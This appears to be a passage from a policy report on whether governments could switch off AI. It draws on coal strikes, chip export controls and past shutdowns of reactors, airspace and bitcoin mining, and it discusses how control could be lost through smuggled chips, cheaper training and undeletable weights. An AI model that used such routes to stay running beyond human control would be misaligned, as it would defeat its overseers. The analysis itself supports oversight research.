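This evidence puts the United States closer to the early column of the table than to the later one. There seem to be few uses of AI that people would miss within hours. But even a few can make a shutdown much more disruptive, because a data centre may run them on the same servers as everything else.

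### Investments that assume AI keeps running

Investors already have much more to lose than most users. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, although revenue is growing fast. Shutting down all its models would cost the company about $185 million a day in sales, and it might still have to pay for the computers.

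Others have lent money on the same expectations. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion in bonds in 2026. Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. The Bank worried that AI might not deliver the profits investors expect. A long shutdown would be one way for that to happen, so a finance minister might oppose it for financial reasons unrelated to anyone's use of AI.

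The money companies have already spent on buildings and chips is gone either way, so it shouldn't affect the decision whether to shut AI down. But bondholders expect to be repaid from future income and would lose money if it stopped. If AI disappointed investors and share prices collapsed, a later shutdown would destroy less wealth, and AI companies would have less money to fight it.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists such investments among the reasons governments could find it politically difficult to restrain AI. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who proposed legal rights for AI systems.) He rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as nearly impossible to reverse.

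### Rivals, lobbyists and voters

Competition with China gives a country more to lose by switching off AI, because it may fall behind. President Trump has warned American states against regulating AI, echoing technology companies' argument that regulation would eliminate jobs and let China gain ground, according to News 12's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on armies to automate.

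A shutdown also prevents less harm if a rival keeps its own AI running. Suppose half the danger in the later case came from a Chinese system. If only the American system stopped, r would fall from 80% to 40%, and the US government would need a 12.5% chance of disaster to justify stopping, more than even its most worried adviser's estimate. A joint shutdown would restore r to 80% and remove much of the fear of falling behind. Peter Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that leaders would accept the equivalent for AI today, but thinks they might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

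AI companies have their own reasons to resist a shutdown. Peter Barnett notes that the people who lead them tend to be those who believe most strongly in building advanced AI, and he expects the companies to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation. They could also use AI to persuade the public. He cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site focused on discrediting critics. He thinks company influence and public dependence on AI each make the other's effects worse. He considers company influence easier to reverse, presumably because elections and new laws can reduce it faster than a society can relearn lost skills.

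Public opinion in the United States is less favourable to the industry than this might suggest. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local ballot measures on data centres and supported some form of restriction or ban in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of these measures. Four of its communities banned data centres using more than 25 MW, and five others approved outright bans. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

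Candidates for higher office also used the issue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how Texas elected a senator who wants to end a data-centre tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a halt to construction until the legislature could pass restrictions.

But voters complain mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Few were voting on whether AI might escape human control. Somebody can oppose a data centre near their home and still rely on a chatbot that runs in another state. They might be as unhappy to lose it as the users who made OpenAI restore GPT-4o.

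### New York's one-year halt

The strongest evidence against inevitable lock-in comes from New York. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. It took effect immediately and lasts up to a year, while regulators write rules on energy, water and other effects. The state acted even though data centres asking to join its grid in May would have drawn nearly 12,000 MW in total (Linklaters, 2026).

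The order pauses only the state's review of incomplete permit applications for building or expanding sites of at least 50 MW, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). It doesn't apply to applications that were already complete, to local permits, or to data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill with a 20 MW threshold, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. One company in the county could go ahead with plans to expand an existing data centre because the site was below the governor's limit.

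A site below that limit can still have a lot of computing power. A 49 MW site can run about 31,000 chips if a fifth of the power goes to cooling and each chip, with its share of the server, draws 1.25 kilowatts, as in the eight-chip server described earlier. That is about 50% more than the 20,000 chips that trained the trillion-weight model in the earlier example.

The order was possible largely because it doesn't switch off any running servers. No one yet depends on an unbuilt data centre for a job or for storing hospital records. Its neighbours would bear the noise and perhaps higher bills if it were built, and they can use AI from elsewhere either way. For them, C is mainly the jobs and tax revenue the site might have brought. Closing a running site would take away existing jobs and tax revenue, interrupt service to customers who may live anywhere, and probably lead its owner to sue. This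 helps explain why Ohio towns could ban new sites while the state's more than 200 existing ones kept running.

New York also had relatively little to lose, because it hadn't attracted the largest data centres. Maine nearly adopted a similar moratorium earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre planned for a town that was struggling after its mill closed. A data centre can have defenders even before it is built if the town has few other prospects. News 12 also reports that at least a dozen states have considered moratoriums, and that most have made little progress.

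Blocking construction could still help preserve an off-switch, because people can't come to rely on computing power that was never built. But much of the construction may move elsewhere, as the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, warned after Hochul's order. If it moves to a country whose officials won't cooperate in an emergency, the off-switch becomes less reliable.

Remedies for voters' complaints could also weaken the off-switch. A separate initiative of Hochul's would require data centres to pay more for electricity or supply their own, which should protect other customers from higher bills. But a site with its own power plant is harder to shut down from outside.

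### Keeping the cost of stopping low

The stopping condition doesn't require C to keep rising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people can hand work to AI without being disempowered if they keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. For example, a hospital could use AI every day and still be able to stop it if the staff regularly practised working without it.

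In the example above, suppose that $20 billion of the later shutdown's $25 billion cost came from services that people would miss within hours. If those services ran in separate buildings with their own safeguards, the government could leave them on and stop everything else for $5 billion. This partial shutdown might prevent 70% of the harm instead of 80%, because a dangerous copy could be running in an exempt building. A 1.4% chance of disaster would then be enough to justify it, and all three of the advisers' possible estimates are higher. With this preparation, the government would be more likely to act than it was at the early date.

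Peter Barnett proposes something similar for a halt to AI development. Governments would ban the training of more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones, so the halt would disrupt users much less. That works only if the existing models are safe enough to leave running. If the dangerous model is already in use, officials have to interrupt a service people depend on.

Some organisations are starting to hear this advice. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) tells companies to plan for losing AI tools, now that several bills in Congress could lead to shutdowns. A written plan is easy to produce, but it may miss software that nobody knew depended on AI. Switching the tools off for a day to see what breaks would be a better test.

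Drills and spare staff cost money every year, so a competitor without them can charge less. The same pressure drives companies to automate in Critch's story. A rule that applied to every hospital or bank would remove the advantage of skipping the drills, at least within one country. It would also counter anticipatory disinvestment, because employers would have to keep training people in skills they rarely used.

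Even a perfect fallback only restores what people could do without AI. The hurricane forecasters would still lose a day of reliable warning, however well they had rehearsed. As AI improves, the gap between what people can do with and without it will probably grow, and so will the losses from a shutdown that lasts for months. Fallbacks are therefore most useful for short interruptions, which are also easier to order because officials can reverse them if the alarm that prompted them turns out to be false.

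## Withheld supplies: coal strikes and chip export controls

Cutting off a supply that a country already depends on is harder than blocking a new data centre. British coal miners tried it three times, winning in 1972 and 1974 and losing in 1984–85. The industry and the union were the same each time, so comparing the strikes gives a fairly good idea of what is needed for such a cutoff to succeed. Since 2022 the United States has tried something similar by restricting exports of the chips that AI runs on.

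### Why coal gave its workers power

Timothy Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, traced much of the political power of workers in industrial countries to coal. As Columbia News summarises his argument, countries depended on a single, concentrated source of energy, so the people who supplied it could shut down the whole system with a general strike. Energy Transition's *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (2017) explains that workers could refuse at every stage, because people dug the coal, moved it by train and shovelled it into furnaces. Miners also worked far from their managers, which made it easier for them to plan together.

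In Mitchell's account, oil weakened this power. Oil needs fewer workers than coal, and they stay on the surface, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines move much of the oil, and a tanker can change course if dockers in one port strike.

Jafari disputes this in *Linkages of oil and politics*. During the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, oil workers held mass strikes and played a central part in creating new organs of revolutionary power, but they then failed to form an independent organisation. Oil's physical properties stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain both the strikes and the failure to organise independently.

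The two views are compatible if the supply chain determines how many people have to refuse and politics determines whether they do. In the number of people required, AI is closer to oil than to coal. Chip factories and data centres employ relatively few people, who work under close supervision, and a finished model can be sent across a border much faster than a tanker of oil.

### 1972: coal that nobody could burn

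The 1972 strike began on 9 January and lasted seven weeks. Although 44% of the National Union of Mineworkers had voted against striking, support among its 280,000 members was almost total once the strike began (Phillips 2006, *The 1972 Miners' Strike*).

*Governing in Hard Times* (Hughes, 2012) reconstructs the government's side from Cabinet files. Coal generated about 75% of Britain's electricity, and the government had built up stocks. The miners had already run these down by refusing overtime for two months, but the power stations still held seven weeks' supply. Officials had expected a strike to last three weeks at most.

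The miners made much of that coal useless by picketing the power stations. They blocked other supplies as well as coal, including the oil used to light the boilers. This oil was a minor supply compared with coal, but the stations couldn't generate electricity from their coal without it. Arthur Scargill, who organised many of the pickets, later admitted that he hadn't at first understood how important the oil was. On 14 February the stations had 8 million tons of coal but could get at only 2.6 million. (Hughes also quotes a total of 6.1 million tons for 9 February, so officials probably counted stocks in more than one way.)

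The government also delayed using its emergency powers. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations in England and Wales, had a duty to supply its customers and couldn't ration electricity just to save coal unless the government declared a state of emergency. Officials recommended declaring one on 4 February. Ministers feared provoking the miners and upsetting pay talks with electricity workers, so they waited until the 9th. In the meantime, power stations burned coal they could have saved.

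Planned power cuts started on 10 February. Medium-sized firms were soon limited to three days of electricity a week, and by the 14th employers had laid off 800,000 people. The board's chairman warned that coal-fired generation would end within two weeks, leaving about a quarter of the normal supply from oil, gas and nuclear stations. Hospitals were also at risk, because an overloaded network would automatically disconnect whole blocks of customers. Ministers were preparing to have troops deliver lighting-up oil when a court of inquiry recommended a large pay rise. The miners demanded further concessions before settling on the 18th.

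On 10 February, in the strike's most famous confrontation, an estimated 15,000 pickets forced the police to close the gates of a coke depot at Saltley, in Birmingham. This had no effect on the electricity supply, because power stations couldn't burn coke. Blocking a few ordinary deliveries to the power stations did far more to disrupt it.

Most of the public also put up with the disruption without turning against the miners. In Gallup's polls, 55% sympathised with the miners in January and 57% in February, while support for the employers stayed below 20%. Anyone who withholds a supply in an emergency may need similar patience from people who lose their heating.

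### 1974: a government that ran out of support first

The miners stopped working overtime again on 12 November 1973, soon after war in the Middle East sharply raised the price of oil. Power engineers and train drivers were also in dispute with their employers. This time the government declared an emergency early, and from 1 January most businesses could use electricity on only three days a week.

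Hughes finds that the new planning let the power stations hold out longer but didn't give the economy another source of energy. When 81% of the miners who voted backed a full strike, the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election for 28 February. His Conservatives won slightly more votes than Labour but four fewer seats. The new Labour government quickly settled with the miners for about £105 million, against their claim of £130 million.

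The power stations never came as close to collapse as they had in 1972. The miners won because the country would not tolerate the damage from rationing for long, though expensive oil and the other disputes helped them. This suggests that withholding a supply may make the other side give in well before its stocks run out. It is weaker evidence that the same tactic would shut down an AI system, which doesn't face elections.

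### 1984–85: stocks, oil and miners who kept working

The Conservatives prepared for a third strike. A plan that leaked in 1978 proposed building up coal at the power stations, arranging imports, encouraging haulage firms to recruit non-union drivers, and enabling every coal-fired station to burn oil as well (Saville, 1985). It also called for a large, mobile police squad, according to *Tory views on unions embarrass leaders*, a newspaper report from the time (Margaret Thatcher Foundation). Most of these measures addressed weaknesses that the 1972 strike had exposed. For example, coal already stored at a power station didn't have to get past a picket.

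By October 1983 the power stations held a record 34 million tonnes of coal. An overtime ban and winter demand had reduced this to 23 million when the strike began in March 1984. David Metz, then a civil servant in the Department of Energy, gives these figures in *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost* (History Today, 2004). He writes that with extra use of oil and nuclear power, the stocks would have lasted about six months against a complete strike. Rationing would have had to start well before they ran out, so the government could have bargained from strength for only about three months.

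The strike was never complete. The union held no national ballot, and in Nottinghamshire 73% voted against striking. At the end of March, about 60 of 170 pits were working to some degree. The National Coal Board's deliveries to power stations rose from 300,000 tonnes a week in early April to 650,000 by September.

A stock of S tonnes lasts S / (b − d) weeks if b tonnes are burned and d tonnes are delivered each week. Metz's figure of six months for 23 million tonnes implies that b was about 885,000.

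| Weekly deliveries | When they reached this level | How long 23 million tonnes would last |
|---|---|---|
| none | never | 26 weeks |
| 300,000 tonnes | early April | 39 weeks |
| 450,000 tonnes | end of May | 53 weeks |
| 650,000 tonnes | September | 98 weeks |

Replacing half the missing coal doubles the time a stock lasts, and replacing three quarters quadruples it. A blockade that stops most of a supply can therefore be much weaker than it looks. The table ignores the seasons, but the true figures are similar. Hansard (1984), the parliamentary record, gives stocks of 15.5 million tonnes at the end of August, which means they had been falling by about 300,000 tonnes a week.

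A minister told Parliament that oil made up 44% of the fuel used to generate public electricity between April and December 1984 (Hansard, 1985). This fits Mitchell's argument well, since the government beat the coal workers partly by switching to a fuel they didn't control.

The board also needed the cooperation of its own staff. In *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike*, Jones describes union leaders in the power industry who privately feared that a victory for the miners' left-wing leaders would undermine their moderate leadership. Workers at the last stage of the supply chain could have helped the strike, but many helped to defeat it.

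On 29 December the energy secretary, Peter Walker, guaranteed that there would be no power cuts in 1985, as Jones recounts in *Cabinet records reveal how news media was misled over power cut threat*. The board met record electricity demand the following month. By February more than half the union's members were not on strike, and the miners returned to work in the 51st week without a settlement.

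Metz thinks a united strike starting in the autumn would almost certainly have won. The committed strikers held out for nearly twice as long as the stocks would have lasted without new coal, which supports his view. But the government might have responded with more imports or with troops. Metz also doubts that victory would have saved the industry for long, because cheaper fuels were already replacing British coal.

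### Chips for China

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines used to make them. Japan and the Netherlands, where other important machine makers are based, adopted their own controls in 2023. The controls were meant to hold back a rival, not to shut down a dangerous AI, but they are the closest case to a deliberate attempt to deny AI developers their hardware.

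Unlike a solid strike, the controls kept changing. Nvidia first designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits, mainly because they exchanged data with one another more slowly. The US government blocked those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let them resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25%. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, partly to help domestic chipmakers. The US government was willing to loosen the blockade for other goals, and Chinese officials were willing to give up some of the supply for theirs.

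Chinese companies used the gaps to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 49% in the first quarter of 2024, though ASML was also filling old orders. The machines it sold to China were older models, since the Dutch government had never let it ship EUV machines there. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed for China before the rules tightened.

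Smugglers supplied more. Grunewald and Fist, in work for the Center for a New American Security cited by Peter Barnett, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the true number is largely unknown. If the median is right, and chips are lost at the 9% annual rate estimated from Meta's Llama 3 run, 140,000 chips a year would maintain a stock of about 1.5 million. As with the working pits, a supply far smaller than normal trade could keep existing systems going for a very long time.

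China has also made progress on its own chips. In 2023 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, produced a fairly advanced processor for a Huawei phone without EUV machines, by exposing the finest layers several times with older machines. This is slower and tends to produce more faulty chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which generated the right light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

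### What the controls slowed and what they stopped

The controls stopped China from buying EUV machines, and for several years they stopped most legal sales of the best AI chips. They probably slowed Chinese AI by making chips scarcer and more expensive. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an obstacle. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of an American policy, except perhaps to encourage his own government to help.

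The chip export controls didn't stop China from training strong models or shut down any model already running. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best public American ones. American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may have been larger.

Even a severe chip shortage can produce a lag this short, so the lag does not show that the controls failed. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's computing power and can use the same training methods. It can match the rival's current model once training such a model takes a tenth of the computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Catching up would take ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years at the slow rate and about seven months at the fast rate.

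The lag also depends on things other than chips. Chinese developers can rent computers abroad, and they can train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in January 2025. The controls seem to have slowed China's progress, but I would not try to estimate by how many months, because nobody can observe how far along China would be without them.

### Four conditions

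The strikes and the export controls differed in four respects that help explain their results.

| | 1972 | 1974 | 1984–85 | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied it | one union's members | one union's members | one union's members | a few companies in allied countries |
| Unity | almost total | 81% of voters for a strike | 60 of 170 pits partly working | changing rules, smuggling |
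| Stockpile | seven weeks, much of it blocked | stretched by rationing | about six months | chips that last for years |
| Substitute | about a quarter of normal power | expensive oil | oil, 44% of electricity | Chinese chips, rented computers, cheaper training |
| Result | miners won | miners won | miners lost | slowed, not stopped |

One union's members dug most of the coal at the time of all three strikes, so having few suppliers isn't enough to make a strike succeed. Unity among the miners mattered more, because every pit that kept working made the stockpile last longer and gave the government time to arrange substitutes. A small stockpile is the hardest condition to meet with AI, because chips, unlike coal, last for years in use. An embargo on chips is therefore more like a ban on building power stations than a coal strike, because it limits new capacity but leaves existing capacity running.

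### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett asks what would make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later, even if they all wanted to. His plan would ban the training of more powerful models and gather large groups of chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. He describes several ways the plan could fail, four of which directly concern withholding hardware.

**Untracked chips.** Smuggled chips leave no reliable sales records, and governments may hide chips too. A state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and few states would want rivals inspecting their military data centres. Although most AI computing power is still in relatively few large sites, the number of missing chips matters more than their share. If the world had 20 million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the remaining 200,000 would be enough for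 ten training runs the size of the earlier 20,000-chip example.

Few factories make advanced chips, so new chips are easier to track than those already sold. That advantage would shrink if more countries could make advanced chips, and it could disappear if somebody invented a way to make them without huge factories. Barnett considers such an invention unlikely soon because new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature.

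**More efficient training.** If the computing power needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 20,000 chips today would take about 80 after five years. At the fastest cited rate, it would take about six after two years. No one knows whether either rate will last, but inspectors who can find a cluster of 20,000 chips might never find one of 80. Developers are also learning to spread a training run across many small sites. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled developer might evade both measures. Governments could also restrict research into more efficient training, but that would do little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

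A government could delete every copy of an AI model and still be unable to convince a rival that it had. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and this is the main reason he wants to prevent the training of dangerous models. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to watch every cluster large enough to run it.

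He considers losing track of chips difficult to reverse and progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse. He finds no clear warning signs that a point of no return is near, so he recommends acting early. The paper gives no probabilities, and its conclusion depends on how dangerous one expects future models to be. But there are already examples of the first two problems under the chip controls.

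### The case for a narrow supply chain

Barnett argues that governments should keep chipmaking concentrated. They could restrict exports of chipmaking machines, at a minimum allowing them only to countries likely to accept inspections later. He would also steer small buyers towards renting computers in large data centres, and require new chips to report their location in order to work.

Renting out AI chips instead of selling them would make them more like coal, because users would depend on continued supply. A company that buys a chip can keep using it if sales stop, but a company that rents one can lose access in seconds if the owner ends the service. Renting would also give chip owners much more power over ordinary customers.

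The main objection to keeping the supply chain narrow is that whoever controls it could use that power for their own ends. Sastry and colleagues favour using computing power to govern AI, but they list the concentration of power among the risks. A government that controlled the world's chips could use them to win trade disputes or punish countries it disliked, and Mohseni's model suggests that a chokepoint may protect only the people who hold it. Barnett's proposal would preserve the ability to stop AI but would not ensure that whoever had it used it for that purpose.

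Using a chokepoint also gives customers a reason to get around it. Sastry and his co-authors warn of evasion and of "decoupling", in which countries build separate supply chains. China was investing in its own chips before 2022, but the controls made that investment more urgent. The controls also invited retaliation. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need and that are mostly refined in China, so the United States could not withhold chips without risking a supply of its own. That autumn the two governments each suspended some of their restrictions.

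Restrictions on chips and restrictions on chipmaking machines may therefore work against each other, because withholding chips gives China a stronger reason to build its own supply, which withholding machines slows down. A government that mainly wanted an off-switch for emergencies might give China access to more chips in peacetime, preferably by renting them out, and restrict the machines more tightly. A government that feared China's present AI systems would find that hard to accept, because the chips would strengthen those systems immediately.

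Shared control could reduce the danger of abuse. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The same idea could apply to chips already in use, if they stopped working unless each party regularly renewed its permission. Suppose three governments each have an 80% chance of acting in a real emergency, independently of the others. If all three have to agree to a shutdown, the chance of one is 0.8³, or 51%. If any one of them can cause a shutdown by withholding permission, the chance is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%.

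The second arrangement doesn't require unity, which the miners lacked in 1984. But it also lets any one government stop everyone's AI by mistake or as a threat. If each had a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 14%. Governments might not accept that risk, and there are no locks yet that they could trust. Barnett notes that monitoring devices for chips still have to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

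## Historical shutdowns: infrastructure that was stopped, and infrastructure that was not

The US export controls slowed Chinese AI without switching off any machines. Governments have also tried to shut down infrastructure that was already running, including power stations, telephone equipment, aircraft and the computers behind bitcoin. In two of the six cases below, the infrastructure was shut down and stayed off for as long as the emergency seemed to require. In the other four, it kept running for years, started again or moved.

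### Armenia turns a reactor back on

In December 1988 an earthquake in Armenia killed at least 25,000 people. The Metsamor nuclear plant, 75 kilometres from the epicentre, was undamaged and kept operating normally, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Armenia*. But the Chernobyl disaster had happened less than three years earlier, and the public wanted Metsamor closed. The Soviet government ordered the shutdown, and the plant's two reactors stopped in February and March 1989, according to the operator, Armenian NPP.

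Metsamor had supplied about a third of Armenia's electricity. *Armenia travels the bumpy road to all-day electricity supply* (Sargsyan, Balabanyan and Hankinson, 2022) lists 1,746 MW of thermal power stations, more than twice the combined capacity of Metsamor's two reactors. But these stations needed imported fuel, and Azerbaijan blockaded Armenia after the Soviet Union collapsed. The World Bank's *A Stronger Power Grid for Armenia* (2025) describes how Armenia then relied almost entirely on hydropower, and quotes an electricity worker who remembers supplying customers for one or two hours a day.

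Jamestown Foundation reported at the time that public opinion had shifted. On 7 April 1993 the government decided to restart the newer reactor, and on 5 November 1995 it was running again, six and a half years after it stopped. According to *New Chernobyl?*, Armenia could then return to round-the-clock electricity. The reactor has since kept running past a closure date of 2016. World Nuclear Association's *Armenia* (2023) reports an extension to 2026 and plans for another to 2036, which would be 41 years after the restart.

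The older reactor could not be restarted because researchers had cut pieces of steel out of its steam generators to study them, according to Rosatom's *Armenia's Nuclear Future*. Both reactors had faced the same closure order and energy crisis, but only the damaged one stayed off. A model shut down under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would be like the newer reactor, because its weights would survive.

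### Chernobyl's closure had a price

The explosion in April 1986 destroyed one of Chernobyl's four reactors. Operators had the other three running again by the end of 1987. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear network, Ukraine sought foreign help in 1991 to close the plant, but decided in 1993 to keep it open because of an economic crisis.

In December 1995 the G7 countries and the European Commission agreed to help Ukraine close Chernobyl by 2000. The Jamestown Foundation's *G-7 Pressure Ends in Deal to Close Chernobyl* (1995) puts the package at $500 million in grants and $1.8 billion mainly in loans, together about 5% of Ukraine's annual output at the time. Bellona (1997) reports that President Leonid Kuchma's promise to close the plant depended partly on Western aid, and that Ukraine threatened to upgrade the third reactor if the terms weren't met. Inspectors had just found poor fire protection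 and bad welds on the cooling pipes in that reactor.

Ukraine had the legal authority and the physical means to stop the reactors at any time. Because other countries also feared another accident, Ukraine could ask them to pay for a shutdown. A government that hosted a dangerous AI system could do the same, and it could charge more if the system looked more dangerous.

Chernobyl's last reactor stopped at 13:17 on 15 December 2000, according to Chornobyl NPP's *The last ChNPP Unit was shut down 17 years ago*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Ukraine's parliament had asked the day before for a delay until April, and that President Kuchma dismissed the request as political games. The plant still produced about 5% of the country's electricity and employed thousands of people. An official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Officials Practice Shutdown for Visiting VIPs* that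 staff had already stopped the reactor in a rehearsal and would try to restart it for the shutdown ceremony.

### Japan's reactors stopped by default

When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 hit Japan, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically within seconds. The off-switch worked, but the fuel kept giving off heat, and all three reactors melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

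Japan's other reactors then went offline without any order to close. Under Japanese rules, each reactor had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident none of those that stopped came back (*Japanese cheer unplugging of last nuclear plant*, The Christian Science Monitor). The government required new safety checks before any restart, and operators also needed local approval. *What Price Nuclear Zero for Japan?* (Quintana, 2012) reports that two reactors in Fukui Prefecture had difficulty getting that approval. On 5 May 2012, nearly 14 months after the accident, the last of the country's 50 reactors went offline for its inspection.

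According to FPCJ's *All Nuke Reactors Shut Down; Can Operation be Resumed by Summer?* (2012), the national government intended to restart reactors once it had confirmed that they were safe and necessary, but public opinion was deeply divided. Running a reactor required agreement from several parties, so opponents could prevent it by withholding theirs. AI systems, by contrast, usually keep running until somebody acts to stop them. A licence that expired every year would instead require a system's owner to get approval to keep it running.

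In May 2011 Japanese Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to stop its Hamaoka nuclear plant, where seismologists expected a large earthquake. He had no legal power to order a shutdown, but the company complied within days.

Before the accident, Japan got about a third of its electricity from nuclear power, according to DW's *Nuclear power off in Japan*. Japan replaced the lost output mostly by burning more gas, oil and coal. Imports of liquefied natural gas rose from about 70 million tonnes in 2010 to 87 million in 2012. A tonne yields about 7 megawatt-hours in a gas-fired plant, so the extra gas could generate some 120 million megawatt-hours, or two-fifths of what the reactors had produced in 2010. People also used less electricity. In the summer of 2011, the government made large customers around Tokyo and in the north-east cut their peak demand by 15%. The extra fuel cost roughly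 3 trillion yen a year, about 0.6% of Japan's economic output.

Two Japanese reactors restarted in July 2012 and stopped again in September 2013. Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors had returned to service.

Dependence alone did not decide how easily countries could close their nuclear plants. Chernobyl was not the easiest to close, even though it supplied the smallest share of its country's electricity at the end. Japan gave up six times that share in 14 months because it had spare power stations, money to buy fuel and open ports to receive it. Armenia had the power stations but no fuel for them. Businesses that rely on AI could also find themselves without a working backup if they keep a second company's model as a fallback without noticing that both models run in the same data centres.

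### Every civil aircraft, in two and a half hours

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew the first airliner into the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. Ben Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager at the command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. He first stopped all take-offs. Just after 9:42, after learning that a plane had hit the Pentagon, he ordered every civil aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever done this, and he didn't wait for his superiors to approve it. The 9/11 Commission later found that about 4,500 aircraft had landed without an accident. By about 12:15 p.m. the country's airspace was clear of civil traffic.

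Sliney could act this fast because controllers were already in radio contact with pilots, who were used to following their instructions. Aircraft are also unusually dependent on the ground. An airliner must land within a few hours because it runs out of fuel, so the order mainly changed where it landed and kept it from taking off again.

Even so, the order came too late for three of the four hijacked planes, and the hijackers on the fourth would not have obeyed it, so it could only protect against further attacks. It also removed thousands of cooperative aircraft from the sky, which made any plane that stayed up much easier to notice. Switching off every AI service whose owner cooperates might help investigators in a similar way, since there would be less legitimate traffic to mask a hidden server's activity.

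Commercial flights began to return on 13 September. The two-day shutdown amounted to about half a percent of a year's flying, and within two weeks Congress had approved $5 billion in compensation for airlines and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

### Removing Huawei equipment

American officials regard equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE as a national security risk, because China might use it to spy on telephone networks or disrupt them. In March 2020 a law set up a programme to pay smaller telephone and internet companies to remove, replace and dispose of this equipment.

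The companies' approved estimates came to $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, could at first cover only about 39.5% of each company's costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. By July 2024, 14 companies had finished. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and most companies got a new deadline of 8 May 2026.

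Many companies missed that deadline too. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) records that by June 2026 companies had certified the work as complete for 53 of 126 applications, or 42%. Most of the others received extensions. In the latest progress reports, 35% of companies mentioned trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% the weather and 11% permits or access to sites. The FCC also proposed to fine one company $14,000 for refusing to let inspectors into two of its premises.

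The equipment would have been easy to switch off, but the programme has taken six years because the companies had to keep their customers connected while they replaced it. Its pace therefore reflects how long a replacement takes when nobody has prepared one. The programme also shows that officials can call something dangerous without being willing to pay to remove it. For more than four years, the government called the equipment a security risk but left over 60% of the cost of removing it unfunded.

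### China bans bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Computers called miners compete to guess a number, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to a shared record and receives new coins. The network's combined guessing speed, called its hashrate, is many exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second. Miners use specialised chips and so much electricity that they look for the cheapest supply.

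China had hosted as much as 70.9% of the world's Bitcoin mining power, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain decentralisation. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown, and provincial authorities began closing mines. Within a month global mining power fell from 197 to 68 exahashes per second, and it reached its low of 57 on 27 June. In September Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported a formal notice that prohibited new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying miners.

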